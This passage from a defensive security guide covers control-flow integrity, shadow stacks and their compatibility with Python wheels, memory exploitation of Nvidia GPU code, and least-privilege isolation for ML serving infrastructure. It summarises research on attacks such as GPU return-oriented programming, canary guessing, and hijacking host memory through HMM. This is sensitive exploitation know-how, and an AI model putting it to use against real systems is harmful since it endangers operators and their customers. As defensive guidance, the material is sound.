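Without CFI, the attacker could redirect the call to any byte of executable memory, including the middle of a function. Coarse CFI uses one label for all four functions, so the call can no longer land in the middle of a function, but it can still reach `run_command`, which is enough for an attack like the one on vLLM. Type-based CFI also prevents the call from reaching `run_command`.

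Even then, the attacker can make the program call `recycle_frame` when it should call `free_frame`. This might return a frame to the pool while another part of the program is still using it, creating a new memory bug. A real program has thousands of functions, many of which share simple types, so a call can have many more than two accepted destinations. Abadi and colleagues' prototype restricted calls only coarsely, letting each indirect call reach any function whose address the program used.

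### The versions in use

Current compilers and processors offer several forms of CFI. The table's LLVM figures come from *Control Flow Integrity*, in the manual for Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler. The shadow stack overhead is an estimate from Fedora's *F45 Change Proposal* (2026), a plan to enable the shadow stack throughout that Linux distribution.

| Mechanism | What it protects | Cost | What the build needs |
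|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM CFI | Indirect calls, by type; not returns | Under 1% for C++ virtual calls in the Chromium browser; program file up to 15% larger | Clang, optimisation of the whole program at link time, mostly static linking |
| Shadow stack (Intel and AMD) | Returns | Negligible | The compiler option `-fcf-protection`, and a compatibility mark on every library |
| Indirect-branch tracking (Intel) | Indirect calls and jumps, coarsely | A marker instruction at each destination | The same compiler option; Linux supports it only inside the kernel |
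| Pointer authentication (Arm) | Return addresses, by a signature | A few instructions per function | `-mbranch-protection=standard` |
| Branch target identification (Arm) | Indirect calls and jumps, coarsely | A marker instruction at each destination | The same option as for pointer authentication |

LLVM's CFI checks that a function's type matches the type the call expects. C programs often call a function through a slightly different pointer type without causing harm, and the check then stops a working program. Clang has an option that treats most pointer types as equal, but the check then accepts more destinations. The slowdown of under 1% applies only to virtual calls, which are C++ calls whose destination depends on the object. FFmpeg is written in C and uses plain function pointers, so a firm that compiles it with CFI should do its own measurements of the slowdown.

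The requirement for static linking is harder to meet. Static linking copies library code into the program file, whereas most Linux software loads shared libraries separately. Clang has a mode that checks calls between shared libraries, but the Clang manual still describes this mode as experimental.

A processor with a hardware shadow stack saves each return address twice, compares the copies when the function returns, and raises a fault if they differ (Linux kernel documentation, *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*). Ordinary instructions can't write to the second copy. Intel processors have had this feature since the 11th generation and AMD processors since Zen 3. Fedora's proposal claims negligible overhead without giving a benchmark, but the claim is plausible because the processor does the work that took extra instructions in 2005.

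A shadow stack wouldn't have stopped the published vLLM attack, which changed a function pointer and left the return addresses alone. Coarse branch tracking probably wouldn't have either, since a C library compiled for it marks the start of its functions as valid branch targets. Type-based CFI in FFmpeg would have rejected the call. A firm worried about media decoders therefore needs to protect calls as well as returns, although shadow stacks are easier to obtain.

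On Arm processors, *pointer authentication* computes a short code from the return address, a secret key and the current stack position, and stores it in unused bits of the address. The processor checks the code before the function returns. An attacker who overwrites the address doesn't know the key, but may be able to guess the code because it is short, or reuse an address that the program signed with the same key and stack position. Chainguard, which sells hardened container images, compiles its packages with the Arm option in the table and with `-fcf-protection=full` on x86, according to its *This Shit is Hard*. None of these mechanisms protects code that runs on the GPU.

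### One unmarked library

Machine-learning deployments get most of their native code as pre-built wheels, so the operator's compiler options don't affect it. This is a particular problem for shadow stacks because they work for a whole process or not at all.

A library that supports shadow stacks has a mark in its file, which the compiler normally adds. On most Linux distributions, the C library glibc looks for these marks when a program starts. According to Phoronix's *Glibc Updated For Recent Linux CET Shadow Stack Support*, glibc's developers left the feature off by default because some marked programs crashed or misbehaved with it. Once an operator turns it on, an unmarked library can have one of these effects, as described by Fedora and in glibc's *Hardware Capability Tunables*:

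| When the unmarked library loads | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At program start | Default | The whole process runs without a shadow stack, and no message appears |
| Later | Default | The library fails to load, with an error |
| Later | Permissive | The library loads, and the process loses its shadow stack |

Python loads nearly all native packages only when a program imports them. On a server with shadow stacks turned on and a marked Python interpreter, importing an unmarked copy of PyTorch could fail. Permissive mode would avoid this by turning the protection off, but that may not work in a process with several threads, which can't safely turn it off. *Building extensions with hardening flags (via manylinux)*, a discussion among Python developers, warns that such a process will fail to load the library. Permissive mode also lets an attacker turn the protection off by making the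 process load an unmarked library.

Fedora has compiled its own packages with the necessary option since 2018, so its attempt to turn on shadow stacks shows what other obstacles remain. In July 2026, several members of the distribution's engineering committee voted against the proposal because they expected it to break PyPI wheels and Nvidia's drivers. They also pointed out that libraries written in Rust had no marks. One developer on Fedora's mailing list recalled, without having checked recently, that Nvidia's CUDA libraries had none either. The ticket by amoloney (2026), in *Change*, records that the committee approved the plan by eight votes to none on 28 July, but moved it to Fedora 46, due in spring 2027, because compatibility with Nvidia's software and with wheels has to be fixed first.

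### Why wheels are hard to fix

Adding one compiler option to the standard tools for building wheels seems like an easy fix. Fedora's developers have proposed this, and in *Add x86_64 Shadow Stack support for Linux* they also suggest adding the option to Python's own build settings, which some packages inherit. Marked libraries still run on older machines, so users would lose nothing.

But in their discussion, the Python developers list several reasons why many wheels would remain unmarked. Some build tools ignore Python's settings, and a package's own build script can override them without warning. The system libraries that auditwheel copies into wheels come from many sources, each with its own build options. Nvidia distributes CUDA libraries as wheels of prebuilt files, which PyTorch loads by name.

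Hand-written assembly is another obstacle, and it is common in the libraries that matter here, including FFmpeg, OpenSSL, libjpeg-turbo and the matrix library OpenBLAS. The compiler doesn't mark assembly automatically, and a library is marked only if all its parts are, so one unmarked assembly file leaves the whole library unmarked. According to Fedora, the usual fix is to add one line to each file.

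Nobody can repair wheels already on PyPI. A firm whose lock file pins a known-good but unmarked version will keep using the unmarked wheel until it moves to a newer release.

Rust's compiler prevents most memory-safety bugs, but Poyarekar (2023), in *rust*, reported that stable versions couldn't mark libraries as supporting control-flow integrity. A Rust library could therefore disable this protection for every less safe library in the same process. Hugging Face's tokenizers and safetensors packages both contain compiled Rust, and serving engines commonly import them. The problem looks solvable, since Fedora's developers tested a modified Rust compiler on over 3,500 packages and only about 30 failed to build, all for unrelated reasons. The wheels on PyPI will need separate rebuilds.

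A library can also be wrongly marked as supporting shadow stacks. Arch Linux's default compiler options did this to greenlet, a Python package that lets a program switch between several tasks. Arch Linux's *Crash when CET Shadow Stacks are enabled* reports that greenlet crashed once the feature was on. The PyPI version had no mark and so didn't crash. A mark usually means only that someone used the right compiler option, so the firm still has to test the program with shadow stacks turned on.

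### Code generated at run time

Some machine-learning software generates machine code while it runs, which is called *just-in-time* (JIT) compilation. For example, Intel's oneDNN library, which PyTorch can use for arithmetic on the CPU, generates loops tailored to the processor it runs on. The program must write these instructions to memory and then execute them, which conflicts with two of the conditions for CFI. Abadi and colleagues recognised this problem in 2005 and were working on an extension to handle it.

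A careful JIT compiler writes code to memory, makes that memory read-only, and only then runs the code, so the memory is never writable and executable at the same time. This gives attackers less opportunity to tamper with the code, but an attacker who can corrupt the compiler's data may still influence the code it produces. JIT compilers can also be incompatible with shadow stacks if they handle calls and returns in unusual ways. Fedora names JIT compilers as a main reason why neither Firefox nor Chrome works with shadow stacks yet.

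The operator can check for memory that is both writable and executable by looking for entries with `rwx` permissions in `/proc/PID/maps`, where PID is the process ID. Turning off JIT compilation may slow a model that runs on the CPU, but a process that only decodes images or video seldom needs JIT compilation.

### A separate process for media decoding

The firm can start using CFI before every wheel supports it by moving image and video decoding out of vLLM into a small, separate program. This program receives a customer's file and returns only the decoded frames. It doesn't need PyTorch, CUDA or Python wheels, so the firm can compile all of its code with CFI.

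A provider could build FFmpeg with Clang's CFI, link it statically and turn on shadow stacks for the same program. The build should include only the formats customers need, which removes unnecessary decoders and avoids some libraries that aren't marked as compatible with shadow stacks. A member of Fedora's committee warned that programs using Fedora's FFmpeg would probably lose their shadow stack because of a video library written in Rust.

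The firm would have to maintain another program, tracking FFmpeg's security advisories and rebuilding after each fix, and copy large frames between processes. This isn't worthwhile for a firm that accepts only text, but it is probably the best use of CFI available today for one that decodes strangers' videos. A separate process also isolates the model's weights and other customers' prompts from the decoder's bugs.

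### Checking what is running

For shadow stacks on an x86 server, the operator can check three things:

1. **Support.** The file /proc/cpuinfo contains `user_shstk` if both the processor and the kernel support the feature.
2. **Marks.** The command `readelf -n`, followed by the name of a library, prints `SHSTK` if the library has a mark. The operator should check every library listed in /proc/PID/maps, which includes those that Python loaded after the start.
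3. **Actual state.** In /proc/PID/status, the line `x86_Thread_features` contains `shstk` if the shadow stack is on.

Only the last check shows that the protection is working, though the other two help explain why when it isn't. Serving engines usually run several processes, so the operator has to look at the one that decodes customers' files. If the same line also contains `wrss`, the program can use a special instruction to write to its own shadow stack, which gives an attacker more options.

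A configuration setting is poor evidence that shadow stacks are active. One version of glibc's manual says that the setting `on` forces shadow stacks on even if some libraries have no mark, but glibc's developers noted in a 2024 change that nobody had implemented this. Container images based on Alpine Linux use a different C library, musl, for which shadow-stack support was still a proposed patch in September 2026 (Moeini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] x86_64*). The firm should therefore repeat the third check every time the service starts and raise an alert if `shstk` disappears. Otherwise, an update that adds one unmarked library would switch off the protection unnoticed.

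LLVM's CFI has no such status line. The firm can keep the build log and use the same options to compile a test program that calls a function of the wrong type. If the program doesn't abort, CFI isn't working.

When CFI stops an attack, the operator sees a crash. A shadow-stack mismatch ends the process, and the kernel log normally records a "control protection" fault. Clang's checks abort the program without an explanation unless the developer has enabled diagnostics. The firm should save the input that caused the crash before restarting the service, because it may be an exploit for an unknown bug. The crash may also be a false alarm, like the greenlet crash.

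### How well hardened are popular wheels?

There seems to be no published count of how many popular wheels have the shadow-stack mark or use LLVM's CFI. The nearest figures come from the security firm ReversingLabs, whose public scanner checks for other kinds of hardening. *Top issues*, on secure.software, reports that 135 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages contain Linux files without *full read-only relocations*. This option makes a library's table of outside function addresses read-only after loading. Without it, an attacker can overwrite an entry in that table like any other function pointer. In 106 of the packages, the scanner found Linux files with no sign of another basic option, which adds bounds checks to common C functions.

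These counts understate the problem for native code, since many of the 1,000 packages are pure Python and couldn't have such a flaw. An Nvidia wheel that secure.software scanned lacked read-only relocations and protection against buffer overruns. The only figures directly about CFI are for Windows, where Microsoft's version is called Control Flow Guard. Of the top 1,000 packages, secure.software lists 141 with files that lack one part of Control Flow Guard, a check on jumps that skip back over several functions at once.

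The firm can check its installation by running `readelf -n` on every native library in its container image. The output would show which packages block shadow stacks and whether any of them is loaded in the process that handles strangers' files.

### Attacks along permitted paths

CFI restricts the paths a program can take, so an attacker may try to do harm using only the permitted ones. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) examined six real programs under the strictest static CFI that would still let them work, and found that powerful attacks remained possible in five.

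Their method works because a static graph has to allow everything the program might legitimately do. A function that copies memory, for example, may have hundreds of callers. If an attacker makes it overwrite its own return address, a label check will let it return to any of those callers. A shadow stack blocks this attack because it tracks which call is current. It doesn't help when the attacker changes a function's inputs or chooses a wrong function whose type matches, as with `recycle_frame`.

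CFI therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. An attacker who could have called one convenient function now has to find a useful sequence of steps that CFI allows in a specific version of the program. Skilled attackers can sometimes do this, perhaps increasingly with help from AI, so a firm shouldn't postpone a patch because CFI is on.

A *non-control-data attack* changes ordinary data while every call, jump and return goes where it should. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (2006) points out that CFI can't defend against such attacks. Abadi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all data in memory, and guarantee only that the program's path stays legal.

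Machine-learning systems offer unusually good targets for attacks that change data without diverting control flow. An attacker can overwrite a model's weights, a classifier's answer, or the variable that records whether a customer has logged in. The attack on Malheur also worked by changing a table of numbers, which CFI does not check.

The 2006 paper proposes *data-flow integrity* instead. A compiler works out which instructions are allowed to write each value that the program reads, and a run-time check confirms that one of them wrote it. This would catch many attacks on data, but the program has to track its writes and check its reads, which is much more work than checking indirect calls. CFI is still useful without data-flow integrity because it helps stop attackers from running commands on the server, which would let them steal every key and alter the weights.

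### Removing the bugs instead

Fixing a library's memory-safety bugs prevents attackers from using them to hijack calls or change data. This is a reason to prioritize those fixes and treat CFI as a stopgap.

Rewriting a library in a memory-safe language such as Rust removes most of these bugs. It suits small components that handle untrusted input, such as file parsers. FFmpeg and the CUDA libraries are too large for the firm to rewrite, and a Rust program that calls them still runs their C and C++ code. Fuzzing takes less work than rewriting and can find bugs, but it can't show that none are left. The firm can fuzz its media decoder with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program at the first memory access outside an object.

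A mathematical proof can show this, within limits, and such proofs have recently become much easier to produce. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. A computer program can check each proof, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

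Such a proof establishes a precise statement, which can be narrower than "this library is safe". The announcement gives the example that single-threaded RISC-V test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The firm's servers have x86 or Arm processors, run many threads and may accept larger files. Before relying on a proof, the firm should check which library version, functions, input sizes and processor it covers.

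The 123 libraries are also only a small part of the software that a large deployment could use. To parse untrusted files, the firm can choose a proven library where one exists and use CFI for decoders that have no proof. If the proven library shares a process with those decoders, the firm should check that it is marked as supporting shadow stacks, because an unmarked library would turn off the decoders' shadow-stack protection.

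## Memory errors and control flow in GPU code

The checks in the previous section protect only code that runs on the CPU. Developers usually write code for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA, the company's extension of C and C++. CUDA code can contain the same memory-safety bugs as other C++ code, and GPUs lack some of the protections that make such bugs hard to exploit on a CPU. So far, these exploits have mostly been confined to research, and in every attack on a machine-learning framework described below, the researchers had added the bug themselves.

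### How GPU programs differ

A CPU program starts work on the GPU by launching a *GPU kernel*, a function that thousands of threads run at once. (It is unrelated to the operating system's kernel.) The hardware runs the threads in groups of 32, called *warps*. All threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction, each on its own data. If a condition makes some of them take a different path, the hardware runs the two paths one after the other.

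GPU kernels mainly use three kinds of memory. *Global memory* holds the weights and inputs, and every thread can access it. *Local memory* belongs to a single thread and contains its stack. *Shared memory* is a small, fast area on the chip that a block of threads uses to exchange data.

Nvidia's compiler turns CUDA code into machine code called SASS, which Nvidia documents sparsely and changes between GPU generations. Important libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, come only in compiled form, so an operator can't rebuild them with extra checks.

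### Protections that were missing in 2024

Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, showed that newer GPUs expose return addresses and can execute data. They confirmed this on five Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 to the RTX 4090, with drivers up to March 2024. Studies from 2016 and 2021 had concluded that GPUs did neither, and that classic attacks would therefore largely fail on them.

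On these GPUs, a program can execute data as code and overwrite its own code. CPUs have long prevented both. Nvidia's page tables contain a read-only bit, but the driver left it unset even for code. When the researchers set it by hand, it blocked writes, so Nvidia could release a driver update that stops programs from overwriting code. Stopping them from executing data would require a new permission bit, which probably means new hardware.

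The separation between threads is also incomplete. Each piece of local memory has two addresses. One works only for the thread that owns the memory, but the other is an ordinary global address that any thread in the program can use. A write past the end of a buffer in global memory can therefore reach another thread's stack.

An attacker who reaches a stack may find a return address there to overwrite. The compiler usually keeps return addresses in registers, where an overflow can't reach them, but it saves them to the stack when, for example, a function calls itself or has too many variables to fit in the registers. Only some GPU functions are therefore open to this attack, which works as it does on a CPU.

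### Four vision models with an added bug

Guo and colleagues then attacked four image classifiers running on an A100, a data-centre GPU. They had added a function that copied part of the input into an array of 64 numbers without checking its length, so a user could cause an overflow by sending an oversized image. The server used Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which does not support address randomisation, so they knew where everything was in memory.

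In one version of the attack, the image carried new code that set weights to a large number. In the other, the attackers reused existing code through return-oriented programming and couldn't choose the number written. Both changed only the model's first layer:

| Model | Normal accuracy | New code, 10% of the layer's weights | Reused code, 10% | Reused code, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 10.0% | 87.1% | 10.8% |
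| VGG-19 | 83.6% | 13.5% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.0% | 58.2% | 84.9% | 65.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.6% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 88.5% |

ResNet-18 and VGG-19 sorted inputs into ten classes, so 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The reused code did less damage because it happened to write small numbers, close to ordinary trained weights. As with bit flips, the damage lasts until the server reloads the model, so one malicious request can corrupt the answers to all later customers.

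This experiment shows what a bug could do, but not how likely one is. Guo and colleagues found no such bug in the frameworks themselves. They cite a survey that found 13 buffer overflows in seven of 175 GPU programs. They also cite fuzzing studies that found crashes and wrong results in the GPU code of machine-learning frameworks, but no exploitable memory errors.

### What has changed since

A year later, *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) examined a small workstation card with newer software. It describes two protections that Guo and colleagues had reported as missing or incomplete. Nvidia's compiler could add *stack canaries*, and address randomisation covered the CUDA runtime library, which had previously been at a fixed address. Nvidia may have added both between the CUDA versions tested, 12.4 and 12.6, but differences in the test set-ups could also explain the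 discrepancy.

Neither protection is strong. A stack canary is a secret value between a function's arrays and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, which the function checks before returning. But the compiler leaves out the canary if a function has no array larger than 40 bytes. A failed check ends only the GPU kernel. The CPU process continues, and the next kernel uses the same secret. If the bug lets an attacker overwrite one byte at a time, the attacker can guess the canary's seven random bytes separately, which takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts. Guessing all seven at once could take about 7 × 10^16 attempts.

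Address randomisation has a similar weakness, because the addresses change only when the process restarts. It also shifts all GPU code by the same amount, so the distances between functions stay the same.

GPUs can still execute data as code. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Nvidia employees, confirms that GPU memory has no permission bit to prevent this.

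Such a bit wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could reuse existing code. Roels and colleagues assumed that the bit existed and found 278 reusable fragments in the runtime library, compared with the 52 that Guo and colleagues had counted. They also found a use for incomplete fragments, which don't load the next return address from the stack and which earlier work had dismissed for that reason. An attacker can first run a fragment that loads two addresses, one for itself and one for the incomplete fragment that follows. PyTorch's GPU library contains 8,317 of these incomplete fragments.

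Every CUDA program loads the runtime library, which alone has enough code fragments to carry out any computation. The fragments differ between CUDA versions, so an attacker has to know which version the server runs. This is a small obstacle if the operator uses a public container image.

### Control-flow integrity for compiled GPU code

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *WARPGUARD*, applies control-flow integrity to SASS. The system is a research prototype, but it needs no source code, so in principle it could protect Nvidia's closed libraries. It works as follows:

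1. When a program loads its GPU code, WARPGUARD disassembles the code and finds every instruction that returns, calls or jumps.
2. It protects returns that it can check, and indirect calls and jumps whose permitted destinations it can work out from the compiled file. It lists the others as unsupported instead of assuming that they are safe.
3. At each protected call, it records the expected return address together with a code computed from a secret key. The code is necessary because the record is in ordinary GPU memory, where an attacker could overwrite it along with the real address.
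4. Before each protected return, it checks the record. Before each protected indirect call or jump, it checks the destination against the list for that particular instruction.
5. If a check fails, it stops the GPU kernel before the jump happens.

Santos-Grueiro analysed 77 compiled CUDA files with 1,343 return instructions. WARPGUARD found the permitted destinations for 154 entries in its list of indirect calls and jumps and failed for 15. In tests that included a version of the 2024 attack, it stopped every forbidden transfer at a protected instruction. Some instructions have several permitted destinations, so an attacker can still swap one for another, as with type-based CFI on a CPU.

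The main version makes programs take nine to ten times as long to run. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from NVBit, the tool that inserts the checks while the program runs. A variant avoids this slowdown by writing the checks into the machine code beforehand, but it supports only one GPU generation and only code that someone has reviewed. It found instructions it could protect in 17 of 59 compiled files.

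WARPGUARD also depends on keeping its key secret from buggy GPU code, and current GPUs have no protected place to store it. It isn't yet clear whether GPU programs need WARPGUARD. Santos-Grueiro searched third-party GPU programs and found return addresses that the code saves to writable memory, but none that an attacker could demonstrably reach and misuse.

### Control-flow attestation across CPU and GPU

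The WarpGuard of Lindenmeier and colleagues is a different project with nearly the same name. It performs *control-flow attestation*, recording the path a program takes and sending the record to a separate verifier, but it doesn't block anything itself. It is intended for robots and similar machines, where a safety monitor could stop the motors if the record looks wrong.

Before deployment, a tool maps the permitted paths through the CPU program and each GPU kernel. The operator also specifies which GPU kernels each launch instruction may start, and with how many threads. During operation, WarpGuard records every launch and identifies the kernel by a hash of its instructions. One thread per warp then logs each block of code the warp enters. Threads in a warp mostly follow the same path, so this produces a log as little as one thirty-second the size of one that covers every thread.

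Linking the two processors lets the verifier detect attacks that look normal on each processor separately. For example, an attacker might make a robot's program launch a different but genuine model from the same software, such as one that rarely reports obstacles. Every instruction on the CPU and the GPU would be legitimate, but launching that model at that point would violate the launch rule.

On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, the verifier detected a reproduction of the 2024 attack when a function returned to the wrong place. Logging every block made eight image models 15.5 to 120 times slower. Logging only function entries reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times.

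Lindenmeier and colleagues call WarpGuard a proof of concept, and it has large gaps. It collects the CPU's log but doesn't check it, and a person has to compare the launches with the rules. A hijacked GPU kernel might overwrite the log before the verifier reads it. The design also excludes injected code and GPU code compiled at run time. Many PyTorch programs and serving engines compile GPU code at run time, so the example firm couldn't use WarpGuard for its language model even if it accepted the slowdown.

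### Legal control flow, wrong decision

Both systems check only control flow, so they would miss an out-of-bounds write that changes a weight directly. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave such non-control-data attacks on the GPU out of scope and say they know of no practical demonstration. *Gerrymandering the Warp* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) demonstrates some such attacks in small test programs.

The attacks concern *collective operations*, in which the threads of a warp combine their results. Suppose a warp receives 32 records and each thread checks one. The threads then vote, and the program accepts the batch only if every record is valid. Real batches are often smaller than 32, so the program stores a list of the threads whose votes count. If thread 5 finds an invalid record, an attacker who can remove thread 5 from that list gets the batch accepted, even though all 32 threads still execute the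 correct instructions.

Other variants change the data a thread contributes, select the wrong thread to represent the group, or alter the data after it is checked but before it is used. The wrong data can come from a memory bug, a user's request, or an earlier stage of the program.

All 102 test cases produced a wrong result. In a simulated search service, 12 of 16 invalid requests got through. Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer, which looks for memory errors, reported nothing in 21 checks. This is expected because a list of threads can be wrong without any thread reading or writing out of bounds.

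The proposed remedy, *Collective Integrity Contracts*, recomputes the list from a trusted source, such as the known batch size, just before the vote. This corrected all 102 cases. It added almost no running time where the list was easy to recompute, but more than tripled the running time in the most demanding test.

The tests were designed to fail, so they don't show how common the problem is. Santos-Grueiro also scanned eight public CUDA projects and inspected 100 of the flagged places by hand. Of these, 45 matched the risky pattern, which is a reason to review the code but doesn't prove a vulnerability. The example firm can avoid much of this risk by using the CPU and the original records to make decisions such as whether a customer may see a document.

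### From GPU code to host memory

An attacker who took over GPU code used to be confined largely to GPU memory. *Heterogeneous Memory Management* (HMM) weakens that boundary by letting a GPU kernel access the CPU program's memory directly, so developers no longer have to copy data back and forth. Nvidia's open-source driver has turned HMM on by default since version 535 on systems with CUDA 12.2 and a recent Linux kernel, even for programs that don't use it.

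*GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues at Seoul National University, describes an attack that uses HMM to take over a PyTorch process on the CPU. The researchers added a buffer overflow to one of the process's GPU kernels, then used a crafted input to take control of that kernel. Through it, they could read the process's memory, including a region that CUDA's runtime library places at a fixed address. They used that region to find the randomised addresses of everything else. They then overwrote the address of a function that the library calls on the CPU, so the next call ran a command of their choice.

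Such an attacker could steal everything in the serving process, including other customers' prompts and any API keys. The last step worked because Nvidia builds the library without full read-only relocations, a hardening option that many popular wheels also lack. The researchers could also overwrite a return address on the CPU's stack, which a CPU shadow stack should detect, but a shadow stack should not detect the altered function address.

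Roh and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia in June 2025. They also built SHELL, a research prototype that restores the boundary. A modified compiler puts data meant for the GPU into separate blocks of memory, and a modified driver blocks the GPU from accessing anything else on the CPU side. SHELL slowed a climate-data program by 0.9%. It doesn't prevent attackers from taking over the GPU kernel, and to use it, operators would have to recompile their software and replace Nvidia's driver.

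Turning HMM off, an alternative that Roh and colleagues discuss, is much easier. Programs then have to mark shared memory explicitly or copy data, as software written before HMM already does. On Linux, the option `uvm_disable_hmm=1` for the `nvidia_uvm` driver module does this, and the "Addressing Mode" field in the output of `nvidia-smi -q` shows whether HMM is active. The firm should test its serving engine with HMM off, and leave it off unless something breaks. It shouldn't assume that a newer driver has fixed the problem unless Nvidia confirms the fix in its release notes.

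### What an operator can use today

Most of the defences for GPU code are not ready for production:

| Defence | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer | Reports memory errors during a test run | Nvidia tool; too slow for normal operation |
| Stack canaries | Detect some overflows before a function returns | Compiler option, only for code the firm compiles itself |
| Address randomisation | Makes code and data harder to find | Follows the operating system's setting; did not work with virtual GPUs in 2024 |
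| cuCatch, CuSafe | Detect memory errors while a program runs | Research prototypes |
| WARPGUARD | Blocks forbidden returns, calls and jumps | Research prototype |
| WarpGuard | Reports forbidden paths and launches | Research prototype |
| Collective Integrity Contracts | Recheck which threads take part in a decision | Research prototype, but developers can apply the method by hand |
| SHELL | Keeps GPU code out of private CPU memory | Research prototype |

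The firm should **limit input sizes** by checking image dimensions, audio length, prompt length and batch size on the CPU and rejecting anything larger than it has tested. This would have blocked the oversized image in the 2024 experiment. These checks take little effort and protect against undiscovered bugs, but only those that depend on input size.

**Sanitizer testing.** Compute Sanitizer examines each instruction as the program runs, so it also works on compiled libraries. The firm should run it on its own GPU code and on each new version of the serving engine, using inputs at the size limits and just below them. On a test system, the firm can also try inputs above the limits, in case the CPU check fails. The tool doesn't catch every error, and a clean result covers only the inputs tried.

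The firm should update the driver, the CUDA libraries and the engine, because new versions fix reported bugs. If it compiles its own GPU code, it should also turn on the `device-stack-protector` option, which adds stack canaries.

**Restarting after GPU errors.** A failed attack may appear in the logs as an illegal memory access, an illegal instruction or an invalid program counter. Ordinary bugs cause most of these errors, but the firm should still save the request that caused the error and restart the whole serving process. Restarting changes the canary and the random addresses and reloads the weights. Several of these errors from one customer should raise an alert, because guessing a canary takes many attempts.

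**The firm should keep untrusted GPU code off its machines.** An attacker who can supply a GPU kernel doesn't need to find a bug. With HMM on, that kernel could read the memory of the process that launched it. Custom GPU kernels often arrive in Python packages or model repositories, and the firm should review them as strictly as any other native code. This matters most on the workstation, where employees try out new packages on graphics cards that both teams use.

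## Limiting what a compromised component can reach

Patching, intake checks and control-flow integrity all sometimes fail. *Least privilege* limits the damage by giving each component only the access its task requires. To apply it, the firm assumes that one library or model file is already hostile and asks what that component could read or change and which network addresses it could contact.

Suppose the firm initially runs everything on the GPU server under one user account. The gateway reads the provider keys from environment variables, and the server can connect to any address on the internet. An attacker who gets into the gateway, as happened to LiteLLM users twice in 2026, can reach everything that account can.

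### Restricting the gateway and the serving engine

Any library in a process can read that process's environment variables and files, so moving the keys from a variable to a file does little to protect them. The firm should take the provider keys out of the gateway and put them in a small separate program, a *credential proxy*. The gateway sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to the provider. Malware in the gateway can still make requests at the firm's expense, but it can't copy the key, and the proxy can enforce a spending limit.

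Some services also accept short-lived credentials, which expire after an hour or so. A one-hour credential might have expired before the October LiteLLM attacker tried to use it, but that malware stole data every hour, so it could have collected fresh ones. Short lifetimes help most when the malware can't send anything out. On a rented server, the firm should also block the gateway from the cloud's *metadata service*, a local address where programs can request the server's own cloud credentials.

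An *outbound allow-list* names the destinations a component may contact and blocks all others. The gateway needs to reach only the proxy, its database and the model server, and the proxy needs to reach only the providers' exact hostnames. Both LiteLLM credential stealers sent the stolen data to lookalike domains, which such a list would have blocked. vLLM needs no internet access once the model is on disk.

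Allow-lists have two common gaps. Malware can hide data in the names it asks the domain name system (DNS) to look up, so the gateway's DNS server should resolve only permitted names. Malware can also send data to the attacker's own account at a permitted provider. The proxy should therefore discard any key included in a request and always use the firm's own.

The serving engine should be able to read the model files but not write to them. A separate account adds new models after they pass the admission checks. An attacker who compromises the engine can still change the weights in GPU memory, but a restart loads a clean copy. The rest of the engine's file system can be read-only too, except for a temporary directory, which the engine needs if it compiles GPU code at run time.

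A *system-call filter*, usually seccomp on Linux, restricts which operations a program can request from the operating system's kernel, such as opening a file or starting another program. The separate media decoder proposed earlier never needs to start another program, so its filter can block that operation. This would have stopped the published vLLM video attack at its last step, which was running a command. The engine is harder to restrict because it may have to start a compiler.

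Filters are also less precise for GPU work. Programs send most requests to the GPU driver through one system call, `ioctl`, so a filter that permits `ioctl` without checking its arguments permits all of those requests. gVisor's *TPU Support* describes `ioctl` as a source of many kernel bugs and explains how a filter can check the arguments to allow only the requests a program needs.

Finally, the firm should build its software on one machine and run it on another. The build machine downloads packages, runs their installation scripts and produces a container image, but needs no provider keys or customer data. The serving machine needs no package manager, compiler for ordinary software or publishing token. Malware in a package can still run on both machines, but each holds different secrets, and far fewer than a single machine doing both jobs would.

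With these restrictions, a credential stealer in the gateway would obtain much less:

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keys | All of them | None, though it can make requests through the proxy up to the spending limit |
| Cloud credentials | The server's own, with all their rights | None |
| Gateway database | Everything, including stored provider keys | Only the tables the gateway needs, with customers' keys stored as hashes |
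| Prompts and answers | All those on the server | Those that pass through the gateway while the malware runs |
| Model files | It can copy and alter them | No access |
| SSH keys and publishing tokens | Any on the server | None |
| Destinations for stolen data | Any address | Only the gateway's permitted destinations |

The gateway has to read prompts to work, so a compromise would still expose them. The firm can reduce this exposure by keeping prompt logs elsewhere and deleting them early.

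### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

These restrictions depend on isolating the gateway from the rest of the machine it runs on (the host). The three usual ways to do this differ mainly in how much the gateway shares with the host.

A *container* is a group of ordinary processes that can see only the files, programs and network connections the kernel exposes to them. All containers on a machine use the host's kernel, so a kernel bug may let a process escape its container. gVisor is a *user-space kernel*, a program that handles most of a container's system calls itself and passes a limited set to the host. A *virtual machine* (VM) has its own kernel, and a *hypervisor* on the host isolates it from other VMs.

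| Boundary | Shared with the host | Cost | GPU support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel and the GPU driver | Almost none | Full |
| gVisor | A smaller part of the kernel, and the GPU driver | Slower system calls and file access | Most CUDA programs, on selected driver versions |
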